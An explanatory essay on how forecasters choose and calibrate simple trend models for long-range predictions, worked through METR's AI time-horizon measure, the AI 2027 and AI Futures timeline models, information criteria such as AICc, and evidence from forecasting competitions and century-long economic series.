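# How forecasters choose and calibrate simple models for long-horizon predictions

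## What a simple forecasting model contains and what must be decided

A forecasting model is a rule that turns what someone knows or assumes today into a statement about a later date. Demographers use such models to project populations, economists use them to project output, and AI researchers have recently begun using them to estimate when software will be able to take over a given kind of work. A simple model has few parameters, which are numbers that someone has to set, such as a growth rate or a starting value. A reader can state each of its assumptions and vary them one at a time. Many simple models are a single curve that runs through past data and continues well beyond the last point.

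A model with few assumptions can still contain strong ones. For example, a forecaster who extends a straight line ten years ahead assumes that whatever produced the slope so far will keep producing it.

### The parts of a model

Forecasters must first choose the target quantity, which is what the curve tracks, and state its units. This is easy for population but hard for the ability of AI systems, which has no natural unit, so forecasters have to pick a measurable stand-in.

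The forecaster then needs a threshold, the level of the target quantity at which the event of interest counts as having happened. How the event is worded can change the forecast a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, cites an expert survey with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between events that sound alike. The review also notes that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree widely.

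The forecaster must next choose a functional form, meaning the type of curve. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every equal period of time. A logistic curve starts out much the same and then levels off at a ceiling. Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and under subexponential growth, each takes longer. The form determines which parameters need values. An exponential needs a starting value and a growth rate, and a logistic curve also needs a ceiling. Forecasters estimate some of these values from data and set others by judgement.

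The last component is the error term, which describes how far observations may differ from the curve, either because the measurements are noisy or because the curve omits something that matters. Without it, the model produces a single date with no indication of how wrong that date might be.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a target quantity called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. They timed skilled professionals on software tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Their 170 tasks included a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script and an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted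 a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. So h is the agent's 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The same two fitted numbers, h and β, give the horizon at any other success rate p, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions. Solving the equation for t, with natural logarithms, gives

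log t = log h − (1/β) × log( p / (1 − p) )

When p is 80%, p/(1 − p) equals 4, and in the 2025 data the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure does not cover all work. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI operates a computer by sight.

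METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale because they range from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from 2025, a ratio of 3,300. The early models would all appear close to zero on an ordinary axis. Each equal step up a logarithmic axis multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, though shorter recent windows give faster rates.

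A straight line on this scale need not mean that AI ability is improving at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth in the horizon could partly reflect the scale rather than faster improvement in ability.

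The measure also has an upper limit, since METR can only test models against tasks it has built and timed. By May 2026, METR was marking measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes METR's November update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

### From a growth rate to a date

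If a quantity starts at H and doubles every T months, then after t months it stands at H × 2^(t/T). Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂( threshold / present value )

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. Suppose an AI has a time horizon of 1 hour, the threshold is 1,024 hours (about half a working year) and the doubling time is 6 months. Getting from 1 to 1,024 takes ten doublings, so the wait is 60 months. The table changes one input at a time.

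| Present horizon | Threshold | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,024 hours | 6 months | 10 | 5 years |
| 2 hours | 1,024 hours | 6 months | 9 | 4.5 years |
| 1 hour | 2,048 hours | 6 months | 11 | 5.5 years |
| 1 hour | 16,384 hours | 6 months | 14 | 7 years |
| 1 hour | 1,024 hours | 3 months | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 1 hour | 1,024 hours | 12 months | 10 | 10 years |

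Halving the doubling time halves the time until the threshold is reached. The present value and the threshold affect the date only through the logarithm of their ratio, so even large disagreements about them move it fairly little. With a doubling time of six months, for example, a threshold sixteen times higher is reached two years later.

The same calculation works on METR's figures. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours, one month of human work, takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, that would take about 3.7 years from o3's release in April 2025, until near the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for the same threshold. One reason for caution is that o3 was above the long-run trend, so a forecaster who started from the fitted line instead would get a later date.

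### Why distance changes the problem

An error in the present value shifts the forecast date by the same amount however far off the threshold is, while an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) gives rough sizes for both. It is by ErnestScribbler, a blogger who re-analysed METR's data with code mostly written by AI. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by 1.2 doubling times. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by one doubling time when the threshold is ten doublings away and by two when it is twenty away. In the January note for METR, Kwa likewise treats the trend's slope as more important than the horizon of any one model, whose error bars have usually spanned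 a factor of about two in each direction.

Choosing the wrong functional form can distort a forecast more than either. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first two together take 1.9 times the initial doubling time instead of 2, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. The first ten take 6.5 times the initial doubling time instead of 10, which shortens the five years in the example above to three and a quarter.

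Near-term forecasters have more data and faster feedback than long-term ones. A utility that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand can fit its model to thousands of past days and check its prediction the next day. METR's first time-horizon trend rested on 12 frontier models over six years, and the errors in their horizons were correlated, because an unusually easy batch of tasks raises every model's measured horizon. Someone who forecasts 2035 in 2026 must wait nine years before the result can be used to correct the method.

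### Two models built on the time horizon

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario, published in April 2025 by a group called the AI Futures Project, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Part of the supporting research was a forecast of when a company would have a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as an AI that the company could run, on 5% of its computing budget, as thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer. The simpler of their two methods, time horizon extension, continues METR's trend until it reaches a threshold. Its main settings were these, with 80% intervals in brackets and all horizons in working time:

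| Part of the model | Setting |
|---|---|
| Present 80% time horizon | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Threshold, Lifland | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) |
| Threshold, Jurkovic | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance of exponential, superexponential, subexponential growth | Lifland 45%, 45%, 10%; Jurkovic 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
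| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

A computer program draws a value for each uncertain parameter, follows the resulting curve to the threshold, makes the adjustments and records a date. Thousands of such runs yield a spread of dates. The program also applies a multiplier for AI-assisted research, because AI systems speed up AI research as they improve, which shortens the time to the threshold. Lifland guessed that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is evidence about the early rise of the multiplier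 but not a direct measurement of it, because the figure describes overall progress at one company.

Under plain exponential growth, before any speed-up, the threshold formula puts Lifland's threshold of 10 years 16.3 doublings above 15 minutes, a wait of about 6.1 years. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is 10 doublings above 15 minutes, a wait of 3.7 years. The 80-fold difference between their thresholds therefore changes the date by less than two and a half years. The doubling time matters more. With Lifland's threshold, the wait is 3.4 years at the low end of the doubling-time interval, 2.5 months, and 12.2 years at the high end, 9 months.

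A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One objection was that the model included no uncertainty in the starting horizon, although METR's chart shows clear error bars, or in the rate at which superexponential doublings shrink. titotal also argued more broadly that a model needs a strong conceptual basis or a good record against data before people base decisions on it. The AI Futures Project accepted some corrections in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, but answered that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

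The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), forecasts a slightly different event, the arrival of an Automated Coder. This is an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI. In two further stages, AI matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, then improves itself without them. METR's trend is still central to the first stage, but the forecasters now use it to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power for training, multiplied by gains in software efficiency) an Automated Coder requires. The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows. Shortages of chips, money or staff would slow that growth, and AI-assisted research would speed it up. These changes, more than new data, moved the group's median date for full coding automation roughly three to five years later.

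One parameter in the new model, the doubling difficulty growth factor (d), is the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to that of the one before. Growth is superexponential if d is below 1, exponential if it is 1, and subexponential if it is above 1. In the January note for METR, Kwa points out that changing d alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it from. The AI Futures Project describes many of its parameter values as intuitive guesses. It also offers a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. For a series that began in 2019, that meant roughly six more years from the end of 2025, but the group's simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

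### Fitting, testing and calibration

Overfitting means fitting the noise in past data along with the pattern. A polynomial with twelve parameters can pass exactly through twelve points, but it will often veer off to implausible values just after the last one. An out-of-sample test guards against this by checking the model against data that wasn't used to choose or fit it. For example, a forecaster might fit a curve to AI models released up to 2023 and compare its predictions for 2024 with the models released that year.

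A prior is a probability distribution over a parameter that the forecaster holds before using the data. Lifland's interval for the threshold, from one month to 1,200 years, serves as a prior. No measurement of existing AI systems directly shows what horizon a superhuman coder needs, so most of that uncertainty remains in the forecast.

"Calibration" has two senses. Calibrating a model means setting its parameters so that it agrees with evidence, as when METR fits a line to its time-horizon measurements. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. A curve can pass through every past point and still have intervals that are far too narrow. Checking the intervals requires a large set of forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has no such set for AGI.

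## How many parameters a long-range model should have

Adding a parameter to a curve never worsens its fit to past data, because the forecaster can always set the new parameter to zero and recover the old curve. But the new curve often predicts worse than the old one, and splitting the forecast error into its parts shows why.

### Bias, variance and noise

Let f(x) be the true value of the target quantity at a future date x. Someone who measures it then will observe f(x) plus noise with variance σ². The forecaster fits a model to past data and predicts a value f̂(x). Different noise in the past data would have produced a different fit, and so a different prediction. Averaged over all the noise that could have occurred, the squared error has three parts:

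expected squared error = ( average f̂(x) − f(x) )² + variance of f̂(x) + σ²

The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. A straight line fitted to data from a curve is biased no matter how many points the forecaster collects. The variance measures how far the prediction moves when the noise in the data changes. The last term, σ², is the noise in the future measurement, which no model can remove.

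A new parameter usually reduces the bias, because the curve can take more shapes, but it increases the variance, because the same data must determine one more number. It doesn't change σ², so the forecast improves only if the squared bias falls by more than the variance rises.

The rise in variance depends heavily on how far ahead the forecaster predicts. The table gives the prediction's variance, as a multiple of σ², for eleven measurements with independent noise, spaced evenly over six years (about the length of METR's first series).

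| Date of the prediction | Straight line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Last data point | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 3 years after the last point | 1.0 | 10.4 | 120 |
| 6 years after the last point | 2.1 | 56 | 1,620 |

The three curves' predictions are about equally stable within the range of the data, but six years out, the quadratic's variance is 26 times the straight line's. If the measurements typically scatter by one doubling around the true curve, the standard error is 1.5 doublings (a factor of about 3) for the straight line's prediction and 7.5 doublings (a factor of about 180) for the quadratic's.

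Bias also grows with distance. If the true curve is a quadratic, the straight line's squared bias grows in proportion to the variance that the extra parameter adds. The quadratic then has the lower expected error, at any distance, only if the true curvature is larger than the standard error of its estimate from eleven points. A longer forecast horizon therefore increases the error from choosing the wrong curve, whether that is the line or the quadratic, but doesn't by itself favour the simpler one.

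### Why simplicity affects accuracy

Scientists have long preferred simple theories, and philosophers have disagreed about why. On the traditional view, data cannot settle what form a curve should take, so scientists must choose it on the basis of simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory. *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (Forster and Sober, 1994) argues that a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike makes the data directly relevant to that choice.

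Their argument compares families of curves, such as all straight lines or all quadratics. The forecaster picks the best-fitting member of a family and uses it to predict new data. Its fit to the old data overstates how well it will predict, because the forecaster chose it partly for matching the old noise. A larger family offers more ways to match noise, so its best member's fit is more misleading. Akaike showed in 1973 that, with enough data, the average overstatement equals the number of adjustable parameters, k, when fit is measured by log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that a curve assigns to the data). This gives an estimate of predictive accuracy:

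estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − k

The subtraction corrects a known error in measuring fit, so it is needed whether or not anyone finds simple theories more elegant. It is also needed when the world is complicated. A straight line can predict better than a curve of the correct, more complicated form if there are too few data to estimate the curve's parameters accurately.

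### The corrected Akaike criterion

Multiplying Akaike's estimate by −2 gives the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, on which lower scores are better. With few data points AIC charges too little for each parameter and favours models that have too many. Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai proposed a correction in 1989, and Soch (2022), in *Definition: Corrected Akaike information criterion*, gives it as an extra charge of (2k² + 2k)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of data points. For curves fitted by least squares with normally distributed errors, the corrected criterion is

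AICc = n ln( RSS/n ) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

RSS, the residual sum of squares, is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the curve. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the other two rise with the number of parameters. The noise variance counts as a parameter because the forecaster estimates it too. According to Bartoń's *AICc {MuMIn}*, the documentation of a statistical package, a common rule is to use the correction whenever n/k is below 40. A straight line has k = 3, so it would need the correction with fewer than 120 points.

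METR's first series had 11 points, by the count in Kwa and colleagues' discussion. For a straight line in logs, with a starting value, a slope and a noise variance, the charge is 6 + 24/7, or 9.4. One further curve parameter makes k = 4 and raises the charge to 8 + 40/6, or 14.7. To break even, the fit term must fall by the difference, 5.2:

new RSS / old RSS = e^(−5.2/11) ≈ 0.62

The extra parameter must therefore cut the residual sum of squares by about 38% to offset its added penalty. A curve with six parameters has k = 7 and a penalty of 51.3, so it must cut the sum by about 98%, which means passing almost exactly through every point. The table shows the same calculation for series of other lengths.

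| Data points | Cut needed for one more parameter (k = 4) | Two more (k = 5) | Four more (k = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 99.97% | No valid score |
| 11 | 38% | 68% | 98% |
| 12 | 32% | 60% | 94% |
| 26 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 2% | 4% | 9% |

The table has a row for 12 points because Kwa and colleagues count 12 frontier models in their results, though the difference matters little here. The row for 7 points corresponds to their 2024–2025 trend, which they trusted less than the long one because it included only seven frontier models. Adding a change of speed to the long trend means estimating two more parameters, the date of the change and the new slope. To be worth adding, they must remove about two thirds of the residual sum of squares. The 26 AIs in Fithian's reanalysis would be enough data to support an extra parameter, provided their errors were independent.

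The AICc penalty grows without limit as k approaches n − 1. Another package, wiqid, sets the score to infinity when k is n − 1 or more (Meredith, *AICc {wiqid}*), so with 11 data points no model with k of 10 or more can be selected.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead penalizes each parameter by ln(n), or 2.4 for 11 points, so one more parameter must cut the residuals by 20% to be worth adding. Forster (2002) concludes in *The new science of simplicity* that no criterion is best under all conditions. BIC does better when additional parameters hardly reduce the bias, and AIC does better when they reduce it by enough to outweigh the added variance. A forecaster rarely knows in advance which situation applies. A preference for Bayesian or non-Bayesian statistics doesn't settle the choice either, since Burnham and Anderson (2015) point out in *Multimodel Inference* that AIC has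 a Bayesian justification and BIC a non-Bayesian one.

### Why a good score does not support extrapolation

The least-squares formula for AICc assumes that errors are independent, follow a normal distribution and have the same variance. It also requires the forecaster to fit every candidate to the same data on the same scale, so AICc cannot compare a curve fitted to log horizons with one fitted to hours. The errors in METR's horizons are correlated, which violates the independence assumption. Eleven such points can carry less information than eleven independent ones, though an error shared by all eleven moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

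The larger difficulty for a long-range forecaster is that AICc estimates how well a curve would predict new measurements from the same process over the same range of dates. In the example of eleven evenly spaced points, the variance averaged over those dates is 0.18σ² for the straight line and 0.27σ² for the quadratic, and AICc penalizes differences of this size. Six years later the gap is 54σ², but the quadratic's AICc score is the same whether someone uses it to predict next month or 2045.

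If two curves have the same number of parameters and coincide up to 2025, when the data end, they get the same score on any measure based only on fit and number of parameters, even if they separate afterwards. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the remainder, has the same limitation when the test points lie among the others. Passing such a test is a reason to keep considering a curve, but not to trust it far outside its data.

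### What forecasting records show

Green and Armstrong (2015) make the broadest claim for simplicity in *Simple versus complex forecasting*. They found 97 comparisons of the accuracy of simple and complex methods in 32 papers, and the simple method was better or about as good in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average. Extrapolation, the kind of method closest to extending a trend, accounted for 62 of the comparisons, and complexity raised its error by about as much. Their evidence includes a review of population projections in which six studies found complex models no more accurate than simple ones and one found them more accurate.

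These results are weaker evidence about the number of parameters than they seem. Green and Armstrong call a forecasting process simple if the people who use the forecast can understand the method, how the model represents prior knowledge, how its parts relate to each other, and how the forecast bears on a decision. They explicitly exclude the number of variables from the definition. One of their favourite examples is a model of American presidential elections with 27 causal variables, all given equal weight. Its errors were 29% smaller than those of the most accurate of the nine regression models that supplied the variables. The bias-variance account explains this well. With equal weights, forecasters don't have to estimate a separate weight for each variable from the data, so the model can include many influences with little added variance.

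Researchers who answered Green and Armstrong's appeal for contrary evidence mostly pointed to studies that equated complexity with the number of variables, which the review's definition ruled out. One team disputed how the review had analysed its neural-network results. Green and Armstrong call their estimates crude because the studies defined simplicity in different ways, and they don't claim to have found every study. They also rated the methods themselves, although they published the ratings. The 27% is best read as a warning to require evidence that added complexity helps, and it shouldn't be used to estimate how much error one more parameter will add.

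Google Flu Trends is a well-documented case of a forecaster adding variables after a failure. It used people's searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were related to flu. The first version used 45 variables chosen from 50 million queries. After it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, Google raised the number of variables to about 160. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared the system with a rule that predicts this week's share will equal last week's and has no parameters to estimate. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Google's average error was also 0.38 in the weeks after the first update, so the extra variables brought no visible gain.

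A week is a very short forecast horizon, and the rule had the advantage of using the previous week's official figure. The researchers' main comparison also used the final, corrected official figures. With the figures as first released, where they were available, the rule still had the lower error, 0.27 against 0.42. In *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a version of the rule that adds a fraction of the latest change, with the fraction estimated from earlier data. This reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.17, so one well-chosen parameter helped a little.

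The same reply distinguishes two kinds of test. When the test data come from the same population as the training data, the errors of a model with many parameters come mainly from variance. When conditions have changed, the model is biased because it was fitted to a pattern that no longer holds. The econometrician Jennifer Castle, one of the commentators, showed mathematically that after an undetected shift in the average, the last-value rule has no expected bias in the next period, whereas the model that was optimal before the shift does. She also cited cases in which complex models adapted better than simple ones. Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that complex models can win in stable conditions, and think the useful question is which conditions favour each kind of model.

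### The Makridakis competitions

Since 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised the M-Competitions, in which different methods forecast the same large set of time series. Green and Armstrong calculate that in the first, on 1,001 series, the average percentage error of the two simplest suitable methods was 34% lower than that of the more complex ones. One simple method assumed no change after adjusting for the season, and the other averaged past values, giving recent ones more weight. The advantage was 27% in the second competition and less than 1% in the third, which used 3,003 series. Green and Armstrong suggest that it shrank because entrants had learned to use simple methods, but the figures are equally compatible with complex methods having improved.

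In the M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018 with 100,000 time series, the winner combined a standard smoothing method with a neural network, and most of the other leading entries averaged several methods. Entries that used only machine learning did poorly. In M5, held in 2020, entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart stores, and machine-learning methods took the top places.

The M4 and M5 entrants had two advantages that a forecaster of AI progress lacks. First, they could estimate one set of parameters from thousands of series at once, which gave even a large model plenty of data per parameter and kept its variance low. METR's trend is a single series. Second, they forecast only 28 days ahead in M5, and in M4 at most 18 months ahead for monthly series and six years for yearly ones, so the periods they predicted mostly resembled their training data. These competitions show that many parameters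 can improve a forecast when the data can determine them, as the bias-variance account implies, but they don't support fitting seven parameters to a dozen points and projecting the curve to 2035.

### Simple models over decades

Tests of long-horizon forecasts are rare because they need long records. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 annual series of roughly 150 years each, on variables such as growth in output per person, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. They fitted each model to the first 48 years of data and forecast the variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, with a 68% interval for each forecast. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process until the data ran out.

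The table shows how often the intervals contained the outcome for four of the six models. Each figure is the median across many series. The constant-average model predicts that the past average will continue. The autoregressive model predicts that the variable will move part of the way back towards its average each year. The flexible-persistence model uses only the slow swings in the data and estimates from them how long a disturbance lasts. The random walk predicts no change from the latest value.

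| Model | Variable | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average | Stable average | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Autoregressive | Stable average | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Flexible persistence | Stable average | 73% | 67% | 58% |
| Random walk | Stable average | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Constant average | Wandering | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Autoregressive | Wandering | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Flexible persistence | Wandering | 56% | 39% | 33% |
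| Random walk | Wandering | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The autoregressive and flexible-persistence models performed well at 10 and 25 years for variables that tend to return to a stable average, such as output growth. The random walk performed well at those horizons for variables that have no such tendency, such as interest rates, although its coverage at 25 years varied widely across series. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

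The constant-average, autoregressive and random-walk models are all simple and differ by only a parameter or two, but their intervals ranged from far too narrow to far too wide. For variables with a stable average, the random walk's typical 25-year interval was 14 times as wide as the constant-average model's. Choosing a form that suits the variable mattered much more than the exact number of parameters, and even a very simple model can be badly overconfident, as the constant-average model was.

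The study is a limited guide to AI forecasting. Its 50-year results rest on very little independent evidence, because each series has room for only two non-overlapping forecasts of that length. Lunsford and West left models with several variables or with structural change to future research, so their results don't show that simple models beat complex ones over decades. They also forecast growth rates for variables that trend upward and used no fixed time trend, whereas a straight line through METR's log horizons is a fixed time trend.

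### Mechanisms with little effect so far

The strongest reason to add parameters is that a factor that has hardly affected the past may dominate the future. In AI forecasting, the usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expect that if training for agent tasks and the eventual automation of AI research change the time-horizon trend, they will speed it up, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow it. Most of their uncertainty about when AI will reach a one-month horizon comes from such changes and from doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work. Their sensitivity analysis varies the tasks, the models and the fitting method, but includes neither of these sources of uncertainty.

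Past data cannot settle how many parameters a long-range model needs. Suppose AI assistance made progress 2% faster in the last year of METR's first series, and that this boost doubles every year. At the trend rate of 1.8 doublings a year, 2% adds 0.035 doublings, which raises the final horizon by about 2.5%. That is too small to detect when the error bars on a single model's horizon span a factor of two in each direction. Six years later, the boost would be 128%, and progress would be more than twice as fast. Selecting by AICc would exclude a parameter for this effect because it barely improves the fit, and the resulting straight-line forecast would miss the acceleration.

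Leaving the parameter out is therefore also an assumption, because it sets the strength of the effect to exactly zero, with no uncertainty. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic makes this assumption harder to defend. A forecaster who includes the effect has to estimate its strength from something other than the trend. A direct measurement of how much AI speeds up researchers would help, because it wouldn't add to k, which counts only the parameters estimated from the curve's own data. A guess adds variance, since a different guess would give a different date.

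Modelling the mechanism doesn't guarantee a better forecast, even when the mechanism is real. During the Covid-19 pandemic in Austria, a simple trend model forecast cases more accurately than the government's expert advisers, who combined several models of how infection spreads, according to Katsikopoulos and colleagues' reply. Those were short-range forecasts, for which recent momentum is a good guide. Momentum is a much weaker guide over a decade, so the case for modelling the mechanism is stronger. Such a model doesn't need many parameters. The AI Futures Model has 33, but Kwa's model of automated AI research has 8.

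## Estimating parameters from measured data

A forecaster needs a starting value and a doubling time to turn a trend in time horizons into a date. METR estimates both from test results. It first fits a success curve to each AI model's results to get that model's time horizon, then fits a line through the horizons to get the doubling time.

### From task results to a time horizon

The raw data are passes and failures. METR's January 2026 task suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as a program's running time, which METR converts to pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance.

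The success curve is METR's logistic formula for the probability of completing a task that takes people time t, p = σ( β × (log h − log t) ). For each model, METR picks the horizon h and the steepness β that maximize this sum over all tasks:

Σ w × [ S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p) ]

S is the share of attempts that succeeded, and w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. With these weights, a family of 16 tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks. Without the weights, the sum would be the log-likelihood.

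The logarithms penalize confident errors heavily. If a model fails every attempt at a task, the task lowers the sum by 0.7 when the curve predicted a 50% success rate, and by 6.9 when it predicted 99.9%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore change the whole curve, including the point where it crosses 50%.

Having too few hard tasks can also make estimates unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks that took people one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it completed none of the few tasks between two and four hours.

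The critic suspected that the logistic curve itself might produce the exponential trend. In the comments, a METR employee replied that other curves also give an exponential trend, because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter re-estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. These checks were informal, but they suggest that the choice of curve affects individual horizons more than the growth rate.

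### From horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage, Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line by ordinary least squares to the models that were at the frontier when they came out:

log(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

doubling time = log 2 / b

With natural logarithms and dates in days, a slope b of 0.0053 means a doubling time of 131 days. The first stage doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out in their reanalysis of METR's data, so fitting the success curves doesn't impose growth over time on the horizons.

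The fitted line depends on every model, so its slope can differ from the average growth rate between the first and last models. In METR's January figures, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes at its release in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes at its release in November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one about every 150 days. The fitted line gives a doubling time of 131 days, mainly because a second version of GPT-4, eight months after the first, had a horizon of only 3.6 minutes, and that low early point makes the line steeper.

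Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the doubling time, repeating the estimation on datasets drawn at random from the real one. Each time, they drew families of tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and recomputed the horizons and the trend line. For their original series, 10,000 repetitions gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days around the estimate of 207. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for the choice of AI models or of where the series starts.

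### What the choice of window does

When it released the new suite, METR (2026) published doubling times for three windows. The table lists them, with 95% intervals where METR provided them. The last column uses the new estimates to calculate how long the horizon would take to grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite | Wait for a 2,000-hour horizon |
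|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 4.6 years |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 3.1 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.1 years |

A working year of 2,000 hours is 375 times 320 minutes, or 8.55 doublings. Counting from Opus 4.5's release, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2030, at the end of 2028 and at the end of 2027 at the three rates, respectively.

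The windows overlap, since the longest includes all the models in the other two, so they don't provide three independent measurements. Still, the choice of window affects the forecast more than the sampling error METR measured within a window does. The interval for the rate since 2023 implies a wait of 2.5 to 3.8 years. The rate since 2024, for which METR gave no interval, falls outside that interval.

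Changing the tasks also made the trend line steeper by lowering early points and raising late ones. On the new suite, the two GPT-4 versions' horizons fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Using the old suite's 289-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 and the old suite's doubling time since 2023, the wait for a working-year horizon would be 3.9 years instead of 3.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. METR couldn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it reused their old horizons to fit the trend since 2019.

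A few more months of data changed the estimates little. Poleg's chart, which uses METR's results file with models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023.

### The long-run rate or the recent one

The long series covers many more doublings, so an error in any one horizon has less effect on its slope. METR extended the series back to 2019 partly for this reason. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues had measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on the longer tasks only. The estimated doubling time was about six months when they added two 2025 models, but about three months when they used only models from 2024. They concluded that no extrapolation from such a short period would be robust, and wrote 66 tasks of less than a minute to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kwa has since argued, in his January note for METR, that whether GPT-2's horizon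 was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the long-run slope.

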